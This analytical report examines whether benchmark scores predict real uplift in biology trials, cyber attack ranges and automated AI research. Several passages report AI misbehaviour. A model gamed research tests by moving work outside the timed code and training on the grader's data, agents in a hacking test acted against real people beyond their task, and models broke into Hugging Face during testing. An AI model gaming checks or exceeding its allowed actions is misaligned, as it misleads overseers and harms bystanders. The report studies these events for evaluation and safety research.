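The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models having cut novices' chances of success by three quarters or having more than doubled them. In percentage points, the interval runs from a fall of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9. This excludes the 10-point rise that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had proposed as a threshold for expensive precautions. However, Righetti proposed that threshold for a longer and harder trial, so the comparison is only approximate.

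The trial was too small because its designers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By an ordinary sample-size calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would take more than 300 people per group.

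The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. The estimate of 1.42 is probably the best single figure from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

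The same statistical model estimates that the chance of completing the core sequence rose by a factor of only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), probably in part because the language models gave no visible help with cloning. Compounding the single-task factor of 1.42 over three tasks, as if they were independent, would wrongly suggest a factor of 2.9.

Active Site says the result for the whole core sequence differs from the single-task results because so few participants finished all three core tasks that one or two lucky ones can swing the result. It says few finished because the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances for each. But multiplying each group's success rates gives 1.2% without models and 2.0% with them, while the actual completion rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The gap is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start on virus production.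 The same people also tended to succeed at all the tasks. Of the nine people without models who produced the virus, five also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of their whole group.

These results show the same problem as the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, which used invented numbers. A risk model that multiplied the average success rates would have understated completions in the internet group more than fivefold. It would also have predicted that people with AI models were 1.6 times as likely to finish as the internet group, when slightly fewer of them did.

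An average over 77 people also reveals little about the most talented one in a hundred. If a model were useless to most novices but enabled a rare, determined one to become a competent virologist, a trial of this size could easily include no such person.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them. These were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The table gives their median predictions for the share of novices who would finish the core tasks.

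| | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. These differences could be due to chance, because the groups were small and individual answers varied widely.

The forecasters' main mistake was to overestimate how much the models would help. Their forecast for people without models was not far wrong. If the true rate had been 12%, a group of 76 would have had five or fewer completions about 9% of the time. If the true rate with models had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer completions about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would have occurred only about 0.4% of the time.

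Unlike the other forecasters, the virologists erred mostly in thinking that people with no experience could do the work at all, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. They expected models to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, a smaller proportional gain than the superforecasters expected.

These forecasts matter because risk models such as that of Murray and colleagues rely on the same kind of expert judgement. When the forecasts of 77 informed people were compared with the measured result, their typical estimate of success with AI models was five times too high. One trial can't show that experts always overestimate AI, and forecasters in other fields have often underestimated it. But the result is a good reason to be suspicious of a chain of such estimates until someone has tested at least one of them.

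After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because their new predictions assume that the obstacles that stopped novices in 2025 will diminish slowly, and later evidence suggests that one of those obstacles was the quality of the models' advice.

### Wrong plans for the cloning task

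The models gave no visible help on the cloning task, even though it began at a computer. Before doing any cloning by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This step required reading and reasoning, so it should have suited a language model better than anything else in the trial.

The models at first seemed to have helped people past this stage. In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids, which implied that most failures had happened during the lab work.

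In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published a different account, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It explains that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The whole model group therefore divides as follows.

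| What happened in the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a plan that could not have worked | 31 |
| Used a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people carried out a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count gave a success rate of 12 out of 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate of how well the group could do the manual part. People who chose the right plan may also have been more careful in the manual work, so the other 31 would probably have done somewhat worse even with a good plan.

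By a rough calculation, better advice could have doubled the share of the model group that completed the cloning task. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed it. Even with perfect cloning, though, at most 14 of the 77 (18%) could have finished all three tasks in the core sequence, because only 14 produced the virus. That would still have been nearly three times the rate in the internet group.

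Bad advice from the models is a better explanation for why they didn't help than for why novices failed, because people without models succeeded at cloning about as often. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, people with models made their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but were about equally likely to request the correct ones.

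Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better, and novices often ask such questions. A repeat trial would therefore quite likely show a larger benefit. However, this evidence is only about the models' advice, since no novice in the trial could act on the improved advice.

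### How much of the barrier is tacit knowledge

Before the reanalysis, people drew two lessons from the trial. Some thought it confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. The first lesson is much more reassuring, because it implies that better models would not remove the barrier.

In the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching somebody do a procedure conveys something that text does not. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without models became more confident that models would have helped them. Of the 29 people who had a workable cloning plan, 17 failed to carry it out.

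But tacit knowledge alone does not explain the pattern across tasks. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells look healthy, and specialists usually learn both from a mentor. The researchers had therefore expected it to be difficult, yet more than half of the participants without models succeeded. Models also appeared to help most on this task, because participants could get clear step-by-step instructions. Models did worst on the choice of DNA, which requires no manual skill. If a lack of manual skill had been the main obstacle to uplift, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

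How well participants used the models also complicates the results. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have been the quickest way to find out what was wrong with them. A few hardly used the models. The rules barred participants from practicing outside the sessions or asking other people for help. A determined attacker would not face these restrictions, but also could not expect a free, fully stocked laboratory.

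In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Some tacit knowledge is muscle memory, some is judgement that an expert could write down but usually doesn't, and some is spread across the members of a team. They estimate how long each level of skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
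|---|---|
| Manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | years |

Jia and colleagues think that grouping these skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is. They note that American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and biomedicine a year, and that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an annual bioengineering competition. These students are not fully comparable to novices working alone, because they have teachers and teammates to correct them. Still, the trial's results fit the table reasonably well. In eight weeks without a teacher, about four in five people learned to measure liquids accurately and most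 learned to keep cells alive, but fewer than one in five managed cloning or virus production.

The dispute depends mostly on another claim by Jia and colleagues, that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial can't settle this because it used a virus that is easier to make than influenza and left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If the claim is right, a model would not need to replace an experienced virologist to be dangerous. But many people could then acquire the necessary skills without a model, so the model would add less. The claim should therefore cause more alarm about biological weapons in general than about AI's contribution to them.

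### A ten-person pilot and a government's tests

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons and research centre, ran a much smaller trial with ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day task in which participants had to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five people used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

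On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Those who failed then tried again, after which chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it. A difference of one person means very little, especially as staff helped anybody who got stuck.

The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In an earlier version of the study, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Participants using o1 did not have that problem, but they complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. A benchmark would normally give full marks to a correct answer of any length, and would not include the particular machine in front of the user.

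Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that their task was too easy, because most people could do it without a model. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Active Site's core sequence was nearly that hard, and too few people completed it to interpret the results. The advice works well when nobody in the control group succeeds. Five completions in the model group would have been statistically significant if nobody without models had finished Active Site's core tasks, but five people without models did, so the model group would have needed about 13. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest letting participants attempt each part of a task even if they failed the part before, which would give researchers more data from the same number of people.

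The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute covers models released up to October 2025. The best of them scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The institute also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so there is little doubt that models helped with the writing.

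As in the on-screen trial, the size of the gain that odds ratio represents depends on how many people succeeded without a model. AISI has also confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by models are workable, which makes such protocols harder to dismiss as merely plausible text. A novice may still fail to carry out a protocol that works for a scientist.

AISI reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not give success rates or say how people without a model did, so the finding can't be compared with Active Site's. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because persistent people probably both ask more questions and repeat more experiments. In Active Site's trial, heavier use was not clearly associated with success at cell culture, although the estimate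 was too imprecise to rule out a moderate association.

In one of AISI's computer tests, models had to design plasmids. They could find the necessary DNA sequences online but struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order. Participants in Active Site's laboratory ran into a similar weakness when they asked models for help with cloning. The plasmid test therefore gave a better warning of where models would fail than their excellent troubleshooting scores, which on their own suggested that the models would be a great help.

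### Finding benchmark tasks that predict uplift

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose building benchmarks from such failures. Researchers would run one or more large laboratory trials, find the exact points at which a model helped or misled people, and turn those points into tasks for testing every new model. SecureBio similarly plans to check its benchmarks against laboratory results.

These trials need detailed records of each participant's work. Active Site kept the conversations with the models, the internet searches and the laboratory notebooks. The notebooks were essential because the request forms alone suggested that 56 people had the right materials, when only 33 of them went on to use the right combination of DNA. Researchers also need the same records for people without models, because a model's good advice on a step adds no uplift if the internet gives equally good advice.

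The benchmark tasks should use questions that novices asked instead of questions written by experts. Mid-2025 models did badly on poor questions, so a benchmark with well-written ones would have overstated their usefulness to a beginner. Testing a model on the original conversations has a limit, because a better model would have replied differently at the start and the novice would then have asked something else. Researchers could partly solve this by having another model play the novice, but they would have to check that it makes the same mistakes as people.

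The hardest requirement to meet is running several trials with models of different ability. A single trial gives each benchmark only one score to compare with one measured uplift. The models in Active Site's trial were excellent at answering virology questions, poor at choosing DNA and of little measurable help with the core tasks. Researchers can't tell from this result alone whether better DNA choices would produce uplift or whether novices would then fail at the next step. They could get several comparisons from one trial by giving older and newer models to different groups, but each extra group would need dozens of people.

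Repeating the cloning task would be a good first test. If wrong plans were the main obstacle, 2026 models should raise the success rate among novices from 16% towards the 32% in the calculation above, with a smaller change in virus production. If manual skill was the main obstacle, success at cloning should stay near the internet group's 18%. Researchers would need roughly 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 18% and 32%. That is more than Active Site had, but well under half the number needed to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing all three tasks.

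Even a good result in that trial would need checking in the next one. If researchers pick tasks because the models of 2025 failed them, those tasks will automatically match the 2025 trial's results, whether or not they predict anything else. Developers could also train their models on the published tasks, which would raise the scores without making the models more useful in a laboratory. Neither laboratory trial included people with some prior training, and a benchmark that predicts uplift for undergraduates may not predict it for them. They are better at spotting bad advice and might benefit from models that still mislead beginners.

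## Hacking tests compared with simulated attacks and real vulnerabilities

Cybersecurity is the best area for checking whether scores on short tests agree with results in realistic simulations and with real-world events. A model can attempt most of a cyberattack in simulation without hurting anyone. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. Biology trials have to stop at a harmless virus, so none comes as close to the real danger. Security researchers also keep public records of the flaws found in real software and the ones attackers use.

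### Isolated challenges

The simplest hacking tests give a model one self-contained system to break into. Cybench has 40 such tasks, taken from professional-level competitions. Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws, and the model has to use a description of each one to make the program crash. ExploitGym has 898, and the model has to take control of the program. These tests don't require a model to choose a target, move through a network or avoid detection, and in many of them the testers have already found the flaw.

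Models quickly outgrew many of these tests. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the firm considered those tests "totally saturated".

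GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench's original 41 flaws but 39.0% on a version OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post by noze. The model is unlikely to have seen the newer flaws in training, so 39% is good evidence of real skill. The score may have dropped because the newer flaws are harder, or because memorised answers explain more of the 100% than OpenAI's check at first suggested.

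A middling score can also understate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the software flaws in its tasks allow the required kind of control. If the true figure is 65% and OpenAI used the standard settings, the model solved about 65% of the solvable tasks (0.424 / 0.65).

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI built its cyber index because its general index included almost no hacking tests. The June 2026 version combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a flaw. Epoch drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and worked out when the line would reach each new model's score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was two to three months ahead.

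The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was therefore very probably ahead of trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Some critics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks they were misled partly by saturated tests, on which both models scored near the top. Two later tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a difference between the models. Mythos Preview also had two versions, an early one that was close to GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. Some published scores came from the early version, so a government that relied on them would have underestimated the version in use.

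### Whether general scores would have shown the jump

Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that there had been no sudden jump. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) relies partly on an early 2025 forecast that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%, which Meserole calls only slightly above the projection.

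But a model that scores 93% fails 7% of the tasks, about half as many as the forecast implied and about a third as many as the earlier leaders failed. The programming scores are consistent with a substantial jump, but the test had too few unsolved tasks left to measure its size.

Meserole also cites as evidence that AI had been finding real flaws for almost two years. An AI system found one in a widely used database in 2024, academic researchers found 15 previously unknown flaws using models from spring 2025, and Google's system had found about 20 by that summer. These examples involve finding flaws, while the jump in Epoch's index is mostly about exploiting them, so Meserole and Epoch could both be right. Epoch agrees that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

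AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, general scores should give some warning, but one general measure gave little. The length of software task that models could complete in METR's tests had been doubling every 4.2 months, and including Mythos Preview shortened this only to 4 months. One extra model seldom changes a trend much, but anyone watching only the doubling time would have missed the jump in hacking ability.

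GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case against relying on general scores. noze points out that it came last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and third on an index of coding agents, even though its hacking results were well ahead of other models'. A company that used those two general results to decide which models needed hacking tests could have skipped Astra, the model that needed them most. General scores were a good reason to expect models to get better at hacking in 2026, but they did not identify which model would improve the most.

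### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time on its isolated challenges, called the 80% time horizon, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. After a year, the horizon would be 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. In May, AISI could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its July estimate of 67 to 91 days, at the smaller token budget, was more consistent with a faster trend.

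Leaving out any one model moved the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger source of uncertainty. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and estimated the times for the rest. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so nobody could tell from these tasks how much longer a task would have to be before the models began to fail.

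AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task partly because, without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

### Simulated networks

On a cyber range, a model has to combine many skills in one long attack. AISI's range The Last Ones takes 32 steps to complete, and its Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system. Both have weaknesses that AISI planted, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted attack route.

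| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, reported December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
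| Zero Energy, reported December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, reported December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports the April results and also that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on isolated challenges. The two kinds of test therefore ranked the models differently, but ten attempts are too few to rank models this close. Even the wider gap in May, 6 successes against 3, would arise by chance about 37% of the time if the models were equally good.

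The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the easier company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last "a lot longer".

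The attacks were also cheap. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they carried out original security research to reach it, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Several features of the test made success easier. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and AISI had disabled a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. The next version will test attacks from outside and inside the network separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

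Other features of the test could make the results an underestimate. The models had no internet access and no human partner. AISI, which calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", thinks that better software or a larger budget could improve the models' performance. The small network had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises earlier tests of this kind for using small networks and fixed attack paths. Zero Energy avoids fixed attack paths, but its network is still small.

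GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and its successors succeeded in every completed run, so the results gave no gradual warning. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Partial scores, such as the average number of steps completed, would help show gradual improvement. AISI reports that average for The Last Ones.

### The same models on easier and harder tests

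Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on isolated tasks, long simulated operations and current real-world software and hardware. The real systems had no planted flaws, and the model sometimes had to find a previously unknown flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
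| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long operations | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems (226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |

The two models scored similarly on two of the three kinds of isolated task because both were near the maximum. On long operations and real systems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often as the other model. A company that ran only the isolated tasks would have known that both models were skilled but missed most of the difference between them.

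Results on the real systems also show that it is hard to predict what a model will find difficult. Irregular had sorted the challenges into four levels of predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, solving 14%, 15% and 17%. Human estimates evidently worked poorly in the middle of the scale, which is a problem for anyone who uses the hardest task a model has solved to estimate what else it can do.

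Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI thinks its own results support OpenAI's judgement that the model meets the "critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, one way to meet that threshold is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The two testers do not necessarily disagree about the model, because "hardened" has no agreed measure. Zero Energy could count as hardened by one standard but not by another. Until OpenAI says how strong the defences have to be, the same results could put a model on either side of the threshold.

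### What a security team changes

Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to investigate an alert or shut an intruder out. The older ranges had even less protection, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the attacker would get through every step 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a model that otherwise finished 60% of its attempts would finish about 12%. If the chance at each step were only 1%, the model would still finish about 43%. A range without defenders can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

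Real security teams vary a great deal. In 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA described a simulated attack in which its own staff got into two organisations. The water organisation quickly isolated them, but the government organisation failed to act on its alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Success on an undefended range may therefore be good evidence of the danger to organisations like the second one. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be especially exposed, because attacks on them become worthwhile once AI does most of the labour.

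Irregular's figure for evading detection is probably the most relevant to well-defended networks, and it hardly changed between the two models. Success on ranges without defenders depends on the skills that have improved most and doesn't require evading detection, so the danger to closely watched networks is probably growing more slowly than results from those ranges suggest. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a better design, which runs the same attack with and without AI agents defending the network. AISI also plans to add active defences.

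### The rise in disclosed flaws

In June 2026, 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, disclosed about 1,500 software flaws of high or critical severity. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch counted only well-known organisations to avoid unreliable reports. Epoch AI (2026) later raised the old record from about 440 to about 490 because organisations keep revising their past entries. A total of 1,500 would be only about three times the revised record, though June's total may also have changed.

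AI almost certainly caused part of the rise, but we can't tell from the count how much came from better models. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI began a similar programme in May. If companies had spent as much on an older model, they might also have found many flaws. Poleg notes in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that a similar count was already rising in February, two months before the announcement. Some partners also had the model before it became public, so the announcement doesn't mark exactly when its use began.

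The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already searched their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Other partners were more impressed, and Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

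Researchers could separate the effect of the model from that of the spending by giving an old model and a new one the same budget and code. When Epoch reviewed the evidence in June, it found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so researchers cannot use the disclosures to confirm or refute a benchmark score for that skill. The disclosures are also weak evidence about the jump in Epoch's cyber index, because that index mostly measures exploitation.

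Most of this work was defensive. By late May, Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 possible flaws, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. Anthropic and independent firms had checked 1,752 of the findings rated serious and confirmed 1,587, or 91%, as eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports. Finding a flaw makes software safer only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. Until then, publishing the flaw can help attackers.

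### Evidence from actual attacks

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a closer measure of harm than the number disclosed. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up two thirds from about 11 in 2025. Monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Exploitation has increased, but far less sharply than results on the simulated attack ranges.

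The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers exploiting known flaws quickly, not to a large number of previously unknown ones. They think AI may be making this easier. ExploitGym tests the same skill by giving a model a description of a flaw and asking it to produce a working attack. The match is suggestive, but the counts don't show which attackers used AI or how many would have succeeded without it.

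The firm VulnCheck found that attackers had used just 1% of the flaws discovered by AI, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people to find flaws more than to exploit them. But attackers use only a small share of all flaws, so the low figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Google's 141 is well under 1% of the disclosures in those eight months, although the two groups may not count exploitation in the same way. The 1% figure also leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people found.

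Meserole says that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at every stage of an attack, and that relatively unskilled criminals have made and sold ransomware written by AI. Such cases show that misuse happens but not how common it is, since investigators see only the attacks that somebody detects and traces to AI.

The most direct evidence that models can attack real systems on their own comes from tests that went wrong. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and then resumed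 most of its work with tighter controls. These controls are sensible, but they make the tests less like a real attack.

GPT-5.5 did well on hacking tests and its release did not cause a catastrophe, as sceptics point out. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the model had safeguards, and defenders were searching for flaws at the time with the help of large subsidies. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if anyone could download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 hacking tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and the gap was smaller in later tests of models up to February 2026. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the more recent jumps as quickly. Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's first published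 range results within a month.

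## Benchmark trends and the automation of AI research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If each new model speeds up the work more than the last did, progress could become self-reinforcing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks this loop into three stages: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces better models. The loop could stall at any stage, for example if researchers had plenty of ideas but too few computers to test them on.

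If the automation of AI research doesn't stall, AI progress could become very fast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models that predict many years of progress within months. Governments and safety researchers would then have little time to prepare for new AI models' capabilities, including in biology and hacking. Developers therefore treat the automation of AI research as a catastrophic risk, although faster research isn't harmful by itself.

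General benchmarks are more direct evidence about the automation of AI research than about biological weapons. AI research happens mostly on computers, so it has no equivalent of the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon, and AI developers already have the staff and equipment. The research produces more capable models, and general benchmarks measure that capability. If AI were making the research much faster, general scores should start to rise faster too.

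### Research tasks that the models outgrew

Anthropic used to treat failure on a set of research tasks, such as speeding up the code that runs on AI chips, as evidence that a model couldn't accelerate AI research much. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview explains why this stopped working. On the chip task, Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of human work, and the model achieved 399-fold. Three of the tasks had a 40-hour level, and the model reached it on two. Anthropic still reports the scores but no longer uses them to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold.

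The model also cheated in two ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before in these tests. On one task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. On another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic left those runs out of the scores.

The model's weaknesses showed up mostly in everyday work. After one user asked it to make a program faster, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a better measurement by chance. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it.

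Anthropic placed the model below the threshold mainly because of this daily experience, which outsiders can't check. METR (2026) found that a similar survey about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk from that model was very low, but based that conclusion partly on its own tests.

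### One line before and one after

Anthropic also began tracking how quickly general scores were rising. It added many private benchmarks to Epoch AI's capability index to create its own version, AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its own models by date and keeps only those that outscored every earlier one. It chooses a break point, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the break. Anthropic tried three break points, each at a model that came before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, lists the slopes.

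| Break point | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one, because the later line then covers a very short period. Suppose, as an invented example, that scores have been rising by 15 points a year and a new model lands 5 points above that trend. If the break is at a model from two months before, the trend accounts for 2.5 points of the gain since then. The total gain is 7.5 points, or 45 a year, so the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 3. If the break is at a model from six months before, the total gain is 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 points, or 25 a year, and the ratio is only 1.7.

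In this example, the new model is 5 points better than expected, but progress hasn't permanently sped up, and the next model could return to the old slope. A single jump and a lasting acceleration look the same until more models come out, and Anthropic acknowledged in April that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

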